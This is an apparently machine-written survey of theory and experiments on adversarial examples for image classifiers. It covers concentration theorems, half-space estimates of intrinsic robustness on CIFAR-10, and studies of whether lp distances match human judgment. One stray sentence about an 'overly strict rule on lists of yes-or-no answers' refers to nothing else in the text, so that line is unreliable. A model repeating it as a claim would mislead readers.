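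If the classifier mislabels 1% of cats, the argument runs as follows:

1. Squeezing all the cats into the mislabelled 1% costs at most σ√(2 ln 100), or about 3.03σ.
2. Call a cat safe if it is more than ε from every mislabelled cat, and let s be the share of safe cats. Squeezing all the cats into this share costs at most σ√(2 ln(1/s)).
3. By the triangle inequality, moving the mislabelled cats onto the safe ones costs at most the sum of the two. But it must also cost more than ε, because every safe cat is further than ε from every mislabelled one.

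The sum must therefore exceed ε, so s must be small when ε is large. When ε is 6.07σ, fewer than 1% of the cats can be safe. On the inner of the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, σ is about 0.045, so this distance is 0.27. The gap between the spheres is 0.3, so expanding one class by 0.27 never reaches the other. Even so, if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, almost none of that sphere's points are safe.

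The main theorem uses the geodesic distance on the surface where the class lies. Its advantage over the cube theorem is that it does not require the further assumption that small changes preserve the true label. If the surface contains only pictures of cats, the altered image is still a picture of a cat. But a short path on the surface may still involve changes that anyone would notice, such as a different pose, and σ for photographs of cats is unknown.

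Dohmatob also extends the theorem to every lp distance with p of at least 1. For p between 1 and 2, this follows from the transfer rule. For l-infinity, the stated result divides the l2 distance by √n, which cannot be right in general. One counterexample is a class of 3,072 independent values, each following a standard bell curve, with a classifier that errs only when the first value exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of the class. The formula implies that changing each value by up to 0.11 is enough to reach an error from at least 99% of the class, but it is enough only where the first value is already above 2.22, which is about 1.3% of the class. The transfer rule gives l-infinity the same ε as l2, regardless of the number of pixels.

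Dohmatob tested the l-infinity version on handwritten digits, using a network with 98% accuracy. Its accuracy fell rapidly once ε passed a threshold, but a result for one network can't support a bound on all classifiers. Dohmatob suggests at the end of the paper that the usual lp attack models may be "too lax" and that different limits on the attacker might soften the impossibility results.

### Theory that leaves the distance open

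Much recent theory still fixes the distance in advance. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) measure changes by l2 and assume that the data are concentrated. They study classifiers that fit their training data better than any classifier of their kind could fit new data. If such a classifier has about as many parameters as training examples, its decision boundary must on average be close to the inputs. To combine a close fit with high robustness, a classifier needs roughly as many parameters as the number of examples times the number of dimensions, which is about 150 million for 50,000 images of 3,072 values each. This result limits small models rather than every classifier. Von Berg and colleagues note that the framework extends to mixtures of concentrated distributions, which can include classes that lie apart.

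*Concave Certificates* (2026) shows that a given classifier is robust on a finite data set if and only if the data meet a concentration condition defined by the classifier's decision regions.

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, lets the measure of change be chosen freely. Huang's "perturbation gauge" only has to be zero between a point and itself and obey the triangle inequality. It need not be symmetric, so its value from A to B may be larger than its value from B to A. Stage 1 of the general theorem does not allow this asymmetry. Each data point has an escape energy, the smallest gauge value at which a permitted change reaches the decision boundary.

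Under several smoothness assumptions, Huang proves how the share of vulnerable points grows when the attacker's budget rises by a small amount t. If the vulnerable region already has an ordinary, surface-like edge, the added share is proportional to t. If a new vulnerable region opens around a single point in m-dimensional data, and the escape energy rises steadily away from that point, its share grows as t to the power m. In ten dimensions, doubling t then multiplies that share by about a thousand.

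These laws hold for many distances, but their constants depend on the data and the classifier. They describe how fast vulnerability grows near a given budget and do not imply that it is large at any budget people would call small. Proving that it must be large still requires concentration under the chosen distance.

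## Do natural images meet the conditions even under lp distance?

An inevitability theorem can fail to apply to photographs either because its distance doesn't match what people see or because the photographs aren't spread out enough for concentration to occur. To find out how much the second reason explains, researchers have kept the lp distance and examined the data. If photographs don't concentrate under l2 or l-infinity, the geometric reply has a problem even if those distances match what people see.

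### Estimating concentration from a sample of images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned the question into a search. Take a data set, an error rate α and a distance ε. Among all regions that hold at least a share α of the images, find the one whose expansion by ε holds the fewest. The share in that expansion is the lowest possible adversarial risk, where adversarial risk means the share of inputs that lie within ε of a mistake. Subtracting it from 1 gives the intrinsic robustness, the best robustness that any classifier with an error rate of at least α could reach. (Without the minimum error rate, a perfect classifier would always make the answer 100%.)

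Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so the search has to use a sample, which can mislead it. Two photographs are rarely within 8/255 of each other under l-infinity, so a region made of tiny balls around 5% of the sampled images would take in no other sampled images when expanded. But it would also contain almost no new photographs, so it would be useless as an estimate. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this by searching only among simple shapes and checking the result on held-out images. They also prove that the best value within such a family of shapes approaches the true one if the number of images and the complexity of the shapes grow together at suitable rates.

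For l-infinity, the shape is everything outside a collection of boxes:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded areas come first.
2. Take the most crowded images, sort them into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region, and adjust the number of images in step 2 until this region holds about 5% of the data.
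4. Expand the region by ε, which shrinks each box by ε on every side, and count the test images that are now outside the boxes.

The method places the error region where images are sparse, because an error in a dense area would put many nearby images at risk. On CIFAR-10, with 40 boxes and an ε of 8/255, the error region held 5.9% of the test images before expansion and 18.1% after. A well-known adversarially trained network mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered images and 53% under attack. When Mahloujifar and colleagues enlarged their region to roughly the same initial error rate as the network's, the expanded region held only 29%.

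### A flat cut does better

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaces the boxes with half-spaces, which are much simpler. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut, such as all images in which a given weighted sum of the pixel values falls below a threshold.

Average brightness is a sum of this kind. Suppose a classifier mislabels only the darkest 5% of photographs. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 shifts the average by only 8/255, or about 0.03, so an attacker can reach the error region only from photographs that are already nearly that dark. If average brightness followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, the share of photographs in the region or within the attacker's reach of it would be about 8%. For images of random static, that share would be more than 99.99%, because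 the average of 3,072 independent values hardly varies from one image to the next. Average brightness varies more among photographs because their pixels tend to get lighter or darker together.

Prescott and colleagues search for the half-space that best exploits this. Under l-infinity, expanding a half-space by ε moves its threshold by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the weighted sum should vary a lot between photographs relative to the total of its absolute weights. They start from the principal components of the data set (the directions in which the images vary most), raise their weights to different powers and set each threshold so that 5% of the images fall on the wrong side. They then keep the half-space whose expansion contains the fewest images.

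They chose half-spaces because of a theorem they proved, which extends the known inequality for the bell curve to data that vary more in some directions than in others, and to every lp distance with p of at least 2. In several of these cases, a half-space is the set that grows slowest. The theorem also gave them a test with a known answer. For 784 independent values, each following a standard bell curve, a region with 5% of the probability must grow to at least 25.95% when ε is 1. The half-space method found a region that grew to 26.4%, while the slowest-growing region the box method found grew to 89.8%.

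| Data and l-infinity distance | Best region found with boxes | Best region found with a half-space |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% grows to 8.13% | 5.14% grows to 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% grows to 18.13% | 5.22% grows to 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% grows to 28.83% | 5.19% grows to 7.34% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 1.15% grows to 7.24% | 1.25% grows to 1.75% |

These figures are informative even if the search did not find the best region. An expanded region contains the original, so the lowest possible adversarial risk for an error rate of 5% is at least 5%. The half-space result shows that, apart from sampling error, this risk is at most 6.3% at 8/255, so the intrinsic robustness of CIFAR-10 is at least 93.7%.

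The last row contradicts one of the conclusions from 2019. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared a network's adversarial risk of 10.7% on the digits with a box estimate of 8.3%, and inferred that the network was close to the limit. But the limit is about 2%, so the network was not close to it.

The l-infinity figures depend less on how photographs are distributed than it may seem, because the cube theorem's guarantee is weak under that distance. The single-pixel classifier showed that even when images fill the cube evenly, some 5% regions grow only to about 8% at 8/255. The l2 distance gives a cleaner test. If images filled the cube evenly, the inequality behind the theorem would force any 5% region to grow to at least 79% at an l2 distance of 0.98. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew from 5.1% to just 6.6% at that distance, so the theorem fails to apply under l2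 because of how photographs are distributed.

### The gap to real networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The top network has 71.07% accuracy at ε = 8/255 in a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from 2024, which appears in *Initial Query* on researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. The robust networks plotted in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27% to 64%.

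A robust accuracy of 71% means an adversarial risk of 29%, when 6.3% is possible. The record may have risen since, but even a network at 80% would be far from that limit. The networks' higher error rates on unaltered images explain only part of the difference. *Auto-ART* (2026), using a March 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, lists a network that mislabels 11.3% of unaltered images and 33.9% under attack. That is an increase of 22.6 percentage points, compared with one point for the half-space. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of current networks' vulnerability on these benchmarks.

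The comparison relies on the proximity assumption, because the leaderboard uses the original image's label to decide whether a network's answer is correct, while the estimates use the altered image's own label.

A more serious objection is that the estimates only show that a suitable error region exists. The corresponding classifier gives the true label everywhere outside that region, and nobody knows whether a learning algorithm could find such a classifier. Mahloujifar and colleagues and Prescott and colleagues both acknowledge this. The objection matters a good deal to an engineer who wants a robust network, but less to the dispute about concepts, because the geometric reply is a claim about *every* classifier, and a single exception refutes it even if nobody can train that classifier.

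### Restricting the search to plausible mistakes

The half-space classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with what the pictures show. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) object that the standard measure of concentration ignores labels. They use label uncertainty, which is high when an image's correct label is in doubt, for example because people disagree about whether a blurred animal is a cat or a dog. The error regions of the leading networks they examined all tended to have high label uncertainty, so Zhang and Evans search only among regions with this property.

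Restricting the search to fewer regions can only raise the lowest possible adversarial risk or leave it unchanged, so it can't increase the estimate of intrinsic robustness. The darkest 5% of photographs, for example, would no longer qualify if people can easily name what most of them show. The remaining regions must include ambiguous images, and if these are scattered among clear ones, a region containing them will grow faster when expanded.

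Zhang and Evans consider the restricted estimates more accurate, and they probably are for the classifiers we are likely to build. But these estimates are no longer limits on every classifier, only on those that make mistakes where today's networks do. A network that has learned different concepts from ours may be a poor guide to where other classifiers must make mistakes.

They also suggest that a classifier could become more accurate and more robust by declining to answer when the label is uncertain. Shafahi and colleagues had already listed a "don't know" answer as one way to escape their theorems, because the labeled regions could then be very small. But they noted that an attacker could still do damage by pushing ordinary images into the "don't know" region.

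### More pixels do not raise the limit

The theorems grow stronger with the number of dimensions if the peak density of each class, U_c, stays the same, but larger images are not necessarily easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, which they enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. The change to each original pixel is then repeated b² times, which makes the l2 length of the whole change b times greater.

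They prove that the limits for the two sets of digits correspond exactly. If every classifier of the small digits is vulnerable on a share p of a class at distance ε, then every classifier of the large digits is vulnerable on at least the same share at distance bε, and the converse also holds. The proof builds one classifier out of another:

- Given any classifier of large digits, make a classifier of small digits that enlarges its input and passes it on. By assumption, changes of length ε fool this classifier on a share p of the class. The enlarged changes have length bε, and they fool the original classifier.
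- Given any classifier of small digits, make a classifier of large digits that averages each block and passes the result on. Averaging turns a change of length bε into one of length ε or less, so whatever fools the new classifier at bε also fools the original one at ε.

The enlarged digit is also b times as long as the original, so nothing has changed relative to the picture. The classes become more tightly packed just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

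In the experiments, networks with ordinary training were far more vulnerable on the enlarged digits. With adversarial training, the distance needed to fool the networks doubled each time the image width doubled, as expected if their robustness grows in proportion to the limit. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attribute the ordinary networks' extra vulnerability to how they were trained.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two ten-class data sets with nearly the same number of dimensions. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 have 3,136 pixel values, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10's more varied images, which are less tightly packed and so lower the maximum possible robustness. The later estimates give this explanation little support. They put the lowest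 possible error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 so close to the ordinary error rate that the limit can't account for much of the networks' fragility.

### A robust classifier requires localised classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of it lies in a region whose volume is at most C · exp(−nε). Here ε is the l2 distance at which the classifier is robust, and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be localised, though a larger share of each may lie outside its small region.

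The proof scales the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1. A robust classifier must handle at least one class well, say "cat", so most cat images must lie inside the region it labels "cat" and more than ε from that region's surface. In high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface, so the part more than ε away makes up at most exp(−nε) of the volume, where n is the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and an ε of 0.1, most cat images would have to fit into less than one part in 10¹³³ of the region.

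Pal and colleagues take the success of human vision, and of networks with proven robustness, as a sign that natural images are localised. They also give an example of how localised data can avoid the sphere theorem's conclusion. All the cats lie within 0.1 of one pole of a sphere, and the dogs are spread evenly over the rest. The cats are packed more densely towards the pole, so that their distances from it are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Only a tenth of the cats are within 0.01 of the dogs' region, so a flat cut at the edge of the cats' region is robust to changes much smaller than 0.1. The theorem's guarantee is empty here because the cats' peak density is infinite. No gap separates the two classes, so robustness does not strictly require one.

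Shafahi and colleagues had anticipated that the density would be infinite whenever images lie on a thin surface within the cube. They proposed adding a little random noise to every pixel value, which thickens the surface and makes the density finite, and then applying the theorem to the noisy images. But if the noise is small, the density may still be too high for the theorem.

### What happens as real photographs get larger

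Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) measured localisation directly in photographs of vegetable seeds (15 classes), photographs of food (30 classes), and AI-generated pictures classified by generator. For each class, they drew the smallest box around the images with its sides along the principal components. They report the box's volume as a number λ, where the volume equals exp(−λn).

For the seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, which correspond to typical side lengths of 0.45 and 0.05. With boxes this small, the cube theorem guarantees nothing about imperceptible changes. At a λ of 0.80, its guarantee applies only once the typical change to each pixel value reaches about half of the full range from black to white. The attacks in the study needed changes of less than a thirtieth of that range.

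The increase in λ with image size is less certain than the basic finding. Fitting a box requires more images than dimensions, and a 96-by-96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions, while each seed class had only 300 photographs. The study therefore added about a hundred altered copies of each photograph, using changes such as flips, rotations and crops, which it describes as a numerical device and not a faithful sample of the class. With barely more images than dimensions, the boxes are probably too thin in many directions. However, the volumes would have to be wrong by an extraordinary amount for the theorem to apply.

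The localised classes may still lie close together. For the AI-generated pictures at 96 by 96, a box around the entire data set had a λ of 2.46, while boxes around single classes averaged 2.70. Most of the localisation therefore comes from properties that all the pictures share. Whether a robust classifier exists for such data is still an open question, and according to the study, separation between real image classes is too hard to test directly.

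It then attacked 192 networks, covering four designs, four training or defence regimes and four image sizes on each of the three data sets. Larger images were consistently easier to attack. For the most robust network on each data set, the paper measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. For food, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5 of the 255 brightness steps to about 1.9.

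The concentration theorems predict this trend, even though the data here do not meet their conditions. In targeted attacks, too, the extra change needed to obtain a chosen label shrank as the images grew, as the study's own theorem predicts for evenly spread data. The match is therefore weak evidence that concentration is the cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry combined with the data or from the design of the networks.

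The block-averaging argument for enlarged digits suggests that geometry doesn't force networks for larger photographs to be less robust. Averaging each four-by-four block of pixels shrinks a 256-by-256 photograph to 64 by 64, and it can't increase the mean squared change. A classifier that shrinks its input this way and passes it to a robust 64-pixel network is therefore at least as robust as that network. Yet the best 256-pixel food network could withstand only about a quarter of the mean squared change that the best 64-pixel network could. (The study shrank its images by a slightly different method, so the small network might need retraining.) The networks for small images typically made more mistakes on unaltered pictures, so the larger networks may give up robustness for the accuracy that fine detail provides.

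All these results use the lp ball. Zhang and Evans use human judgment to help decide which mistakes are plausible, but they still measure distance with lp. The results weaken the geometric reply because, for photographs, they remove much of the support for its first step, the theorem about a distance. They do not test its second step, that images within that distance are the same to a human. They also leave open whether photographs concentrate under another distance. A measure that treats a shift in brightness or position as tiny would bring many photographs closer together, and data that do not concentrate under l2 might concentrate under that measure.

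## When does an lp ball disagree with human judgment?

An lp ball disagrees with human judgment when it contains images that people would label differently from the image at its centre, or when it leaves out changes that people would ignore. The first case undermines step 2 of the geometric reply, the claim that inputs within epsilon of each other are the same to a human.

### Equal distances, different effects on people

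Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people online to choose one of ten labels for each small image they saw. Each person saw 25 images of one kind: unaltered images, images altered to fool a network while still looking right to people, or images altered by a similar lp distance to fool both. The researchers could then compare the groups' answers to detect whether the alterations changed what people saw.

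For the l0 study, a team member edited 75 handwritten digits by hand, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. An automatic attack aimed only at the network changed 4.9%. The other two studies used CIFAR-10 photographs and two versions of one attack algorithm. One version kept the altered picture's structural similarity to the original high, and the other kept it low. (Structural similarity is a formula that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern.)

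| Images and distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, l0 of 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At an l2 distance of exactly 6, an average of 89% of people's answers matched the original label for one pattern of change and 57% for another, so the distance alone isn't enough to tell whether a change is harmless.

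People who mislabelled the edited digits were almost as confident as those who saw the originals, which suggests that the edits had turned them into other digits. For the photographs, average confidence fell from above 4 to about 3 on a five-point scale, so many of them had probably just become unclear. Sharif and colleagues stress that their results don't show that published attacks are visible. An attack aimed only at a network doesn't need to change what people see, even if the ball is large enough to allow it.

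### Digits that people relabel and networks do not

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for small changes to an image that alter the label people give it but leave the classifier's answer the same. They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples, though these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the human label changes. The overly strict rule on lists of yes-or-no answers made this kind of mistake when it kept answering "negative" after the list had become positive.

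One example is a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before reading a digit. Most pixels in the digit images are already close to 0 or 1, so changing them by just under 0.5 rarely affects the rounded picture, and the classifier is very robust under l-infinity. But a picture that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical after rounding.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the study. Both papers use the same method to build the images, and it never consults the classifier under test:

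1. Take a digit, say an 8. Slightly rotate, shift, stretch and resize training images of other digits, and find the one that lies closest to the 8, say a 3.
2. For l0, group the pixels where the two images differ into clusters, and copy different combinations of clusters from the 3 onto the 8. A generative network then scores which result looks most like a real digit.
3. For l-infinity, move every pixel of the 8 towards the 3 by no more than the chosen epsilon.

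One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

| Change to the digit | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| l0, automatic | 55% |
| l-infinity of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l-infinity of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
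| l-infinity of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l-infinity of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful l0 changes altered 26 pixels on average. The 55% may be a little high, because the 2019 text reports 48 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which add up to 100. For l-infinity, the text gives 14 and the table gives 21. The higher figures may include images on which a new label got the most votes but less than 70% of them.

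Tramèr and colleagues then tested classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. At an epsilon of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to a third of them, while a network adversarially trained at that epsilon gave it to none. This comparison involves only about 21 images and depends on the choice of undefended network, since the undefended network in the 2019 paper also gave the new label to none. They got better evidence by training networks of the same design with different values of epsilon. The larger the epsilon, the less often a network's labels for the relabelled digits matched people's, and even training at 0.1 or below produced fewer matches than no defence.

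Another classifier in the study came with a proof that it would give the original label to at least 87% of test digits after any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images with that limit, it kept the original label for 96%, but its label matched the human label for only about 60%. On the 50 images made by hand, the match was 12%. The proof is correct, but it rests on the assumption that the original label stays right throughout the ball.

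Such classifiers still score well on ordinary tests, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how people prepare data sets. The digits in the standard collection are centred, straight and almost purely black and white, so the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8. A change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't destroy this clue, but it would probably be almost useless across all the digits that people can read. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained with a large epsilon still did worse than an undefended network.

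This evidence supports the argument from diverging concepts in a way that ordinary adversarial examples do not. It shows that a classifier's concept can differ from ours because the classifier ignores something we rely on, and that a high robustness score can hide the difference.

### The standard ball on CIFAR-10

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the usual CIFAR-10 ball, at 8/255, also contains images that people label differently from the originals, as the balls for digits at 0.3 and photographs at 0.1 do. The study used a network that classified 73.7% of 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network and marked their confidence in each answer as high or low.

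An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, about 280 images, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. In the rest, they could not clearly make out the original object.

The evidence is thin because it comes from three raters, all of whom worked on the project. On average, they gave the original label to about 64% of the altered images. The paper reports a drop of 25% from the unaltered versions, which implies that the raters also mislabelled at least a tenth of those, so some of the 727 images were probably hard to recognise before the attack. The paper also estimates that people would score about 90% on the whole altered test set, but this assumes they would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images that did not fool the network,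 which the raters were not asked to label.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect at the same epsilon. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, mostly called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the network did. This is an anecdote about two pictures, but together with the 280 images it suggests that a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what people see.

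The invalid images account for some of the gap between real networks and the intrinsic robustness that Prescott and colleagues estimated. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded these images, their network's accuracy under attack rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, leaving an error rate of 20.5%. The half-space estimate puts the lowest possible error rate at no more than about 6.3%, so most of the gap remains.

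Images that people would label differently after an attack can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that was changed into something between a horse and a dog by a weaker attack, of the kind used in adversarial training. Adversarial training gives every image in the ball the original label, so it would teach the network to classify this picture as a horse.

### What the theorems count as a failure

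If an attack changes a photo of a bird into one that people call a deer, a classifier that changes its answer to "deer" is right. That answer still counts as an error on a leaderboard that keeps the label "bird", and also in the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues.

If a change within epsilon turns a picture of a bird into a picture of a deer, an error-region theorem counts "deer" as correct and "bird" as an error, although people can see the change. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with the concentric spheres. Their classifier ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. If an attacker increases only those coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it reaches the outer sphere, the classifier still labels it "inner". A search for ordinary adversarial examples on the inner sphere would find nothing, because the classifier labels every point there correctly. With photographs, a ball that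 contains images whose correct label has changed may also contain genuine adversarial examples, and for today's networks it often does.

### Changes that people ignore

Sharif and colleagues argue that a small lp distance is neither sufficient nor necessary for two images to look alike. For the second claim, they rely on earlier experiments in which slight rotations and shifts fooled networks, and they did not run their own user study on such images. They measured two of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the l2 distance from the original was at least 15.8, and the l-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

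A much larger ball would include these pictures, but it would also include ruined ones. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 images by an l2 distance of about 16 while keeping the attacked network fully confident in the original label. A second network, which stood in for human viewers, recognised about 49% of the altered images. It recognised only about 15% when Borji instead added random noise of the same l2 length, not much better than guessing among ten classes. A pilot with five people supported the finding that the altered images are hard to recognise, but it was too small to compare the two kinds of change. So for images of this size, a picture of a dog can be roughly as far in l2 distance from a slightly shifted copy as from something close to static.

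On larger photographs, noise often affects human judgment less than replacing the object does, even when the two changes have similar l2 lengths. Jacobsen and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis ball with an almost invisible alteration of length 24.3. Replacing the ball with a strawberry gives a length of only 23.2, so any l2 ball around the original photograph that contains the almost invisible change also contains the strawberry. Tramèr and colleagues turn a goldfinch into a pineapple with a change of length 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible. That noise shifts each value in a 224-by-224 image by about 0.05, whereas noise of length 16 shifts each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.29.

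A proof of safety or danger inside an lp ball therefore doesn't cover shifting an image by a few pixels. But researchers can't assume that people will overlook a change that is large in lp distance. *SCOOTER* (2025), a protocol for testing whether human viewers notice attacks, documents pitfalls in earlier claims that attacks without an lp limit are imperceptible.

Tramèr and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma in training robust networks. For each image, some smallest change would make people give it a different label. If the network is robust only to changes smaller than that, it may still fail on larger changes that people ignore. If it is robust to larger changes, it must mislabel the image that people have relabelled. A distance could avoid this by placing each image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that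 constructing such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people, because one could use the distance to label any new image by finding the nearest of a set of examples, one from each class.

### Can a smaller ball avoid the problem?

The best defense of lp norms is that a small enough ball may contain only images that look alike. Sharif and colleagues accept that fooling people may be impossible at thresholds lower than theirs, but they point out that attacks on networks might also fail at those thresholds.

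These attacks still succeed against ordinary networks. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one had been altered. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions: the original and attacks at l-infinity distances of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People spotted more than 80% of the alterations at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but almost always missed those at 1/255. Attacks at 1/255 still reduced one undefended network's accuracy on the birds from 73.7% to 0.15%. The study measured whether people noticed a change, not whether they relabeled the bird, so it is a stricter test than step 2 requires.

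There are therefore enough examples to support the argument from diverging concepts at a radius where step 2 looks secure, but not enough to support the geometric reply, because the theorems guarantee very little at that radius. The data set has 200 bird species. Even if the images of each species filled a two-hundredth of the cube evenly and the classifier labelled every image correctly, the inequality behind the cube theorem would guarantee a differently labelled neighbour within 1/255 for only about 3% of images.

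The guarantees become substantial only at distances where people's labels change too:

- *Digits under l0.* With 784 pixels, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues requires 65 changed pixels to cover 99% of a class, even if the class fills the cube evenly. For 26 pixels, the average in the successful l0 changes, it covers at most 16%.
- *Photographs under l2.* For the vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the guarantee starts only at a distance of about 28. People already mislabelled 43% of CIFAR-10 images after the more damaging changes of length 6. A plain mid-grey square is within 27.7 of every possible image of this size, so at 28 every ball contains it.

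This mismatch follows from the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues, which cover every way of labelling images, including the way people would label them (with "no label applies" as an option). Suppose a theorem guarantees that, at some epsilon, 99% of cat photographs are either mislabelled or within epsilon of a differently labelled image. People's labels are correct by definition here, so 99% of cat photographs must be within epsilon of a picture that people would not call a cat. Step 2 is then false for those photographs. An epsilon small enough for step 2 to hold is therefore too small for the theorem to guarantee anything, whichever norm it uses.

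Error-region theorems have the same problem if they rely on concentration across all images. If cats made up a tenth of the probability, almost every image would be a short distance from an image of a cat, including most photographs of dogs.

Theorems about concentration within a single class, such as Dohmatob's, avoid the problem because the altered image stays in the class. But they require each class to concentrate at a distance that people ignore. The half-space estimate is evidence against this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where expanding a region with about 5% of the images raised its share to only 6.3%. If all ten classes were strongly concentrated at that distance, the expanded region would have covered almost all of at least one class, and therefore nearly 10% of the data or more.

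## Do the theorems apply to human vision as well?

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove a bound that holds for every way of labelling images and consider what it means for human vision.

### A bound on every labelling

A classifier labels every possible image of n by n pixels, with h colour values per pixel and a fixed number of brightness steps for each value. A class is the set of all images with the same label. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. Nearly all possible images look like static, so any class too large to be interesting is almost entirely static.

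They link two images whenever they differ in exactly one colour value. This produces a Hamming graph, in which the number of steps from one image to another equals their l0 distance. The proof then works for any interesting class:

1. Call an image safe if k steps are not enough to get from it to an image outside the class.
2. Start with the safe images and add every image within k steps of them. By the definition of "safe", the enlarged set still lies inside the class, so it fills at most half of the graph.
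3. An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming graphs gives the smallest factor by which such a set can grow in k steps.
4. The enlarged set is no larger than the class, so the safe images make up at most one part in that factor.

If k is 2 + c · n · √h, the safe share is below 2 · exp(−2c²). For 224-by-224 colour images, n is 224 and h is 3. With c set to 1.63, at most 1% of the images in any interesting class can be safe from changes to about 633 of their 150,528 values. If changing all three colours of a pixel counts as one change, about 367 of the 50,176 pixels are enough.

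A better proof could not lower the bound of 633 changes below about 94, because Dai and Gifford construct a classifier for which at least 1% of dark images are safe from about 94 changes. The classifier adds up all the values in an image to separate dark images from bright ones. They also prove a bound for l2 that depends on the number of brightness steps. With the usual 256 steps, the bound is a distance of 6.3, the length of a change that shifts every value by about 4 steps.

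The guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues disappears for tightly packed classes, but Dai and Gifford's is just as strong for a class with one in a trillion of all images as for a class with half of them. They differ because Dai and Gifford draw the starting image evenly from everything the classifier puts in the class, whereas Shafahi and colleagues allow for an uneven distribution, such as that of real photographs.

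### A person in a room

Dai and Gifford imagine turning a person into a classifier by using a room with a monitor. When an image arrives, a computer checks whether the person has seen it before and, if so, repeats the earlier answer. Otherwise the monitor displays the image, and the person picks a label or declines to give one. The record ensures that each image has only one answer, even if the person would choose differently on another day. Somebody could build this system, so the theorem has to hold for it.

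Dai and Gifford assume that the person leaves at least half of all images unlabelled, which is true if no label fits static. The labelled images together then form an interesting class, so at least 99% of them can be turned into an image the person would not label by changing at most 633 values.

They suggest that line drawings explain how such a small change can matter to people. A one-pixel-wide line across the picture takes only about 224 pixels, and a circle about half as wide as the picture takes 367. In one illustration, they lay a line drawing of a parachute over a photograph and over static, and it is plainly visible in both. The drawing is small under l0 and l1 because it changes few pixels, but it is not imperceptible.

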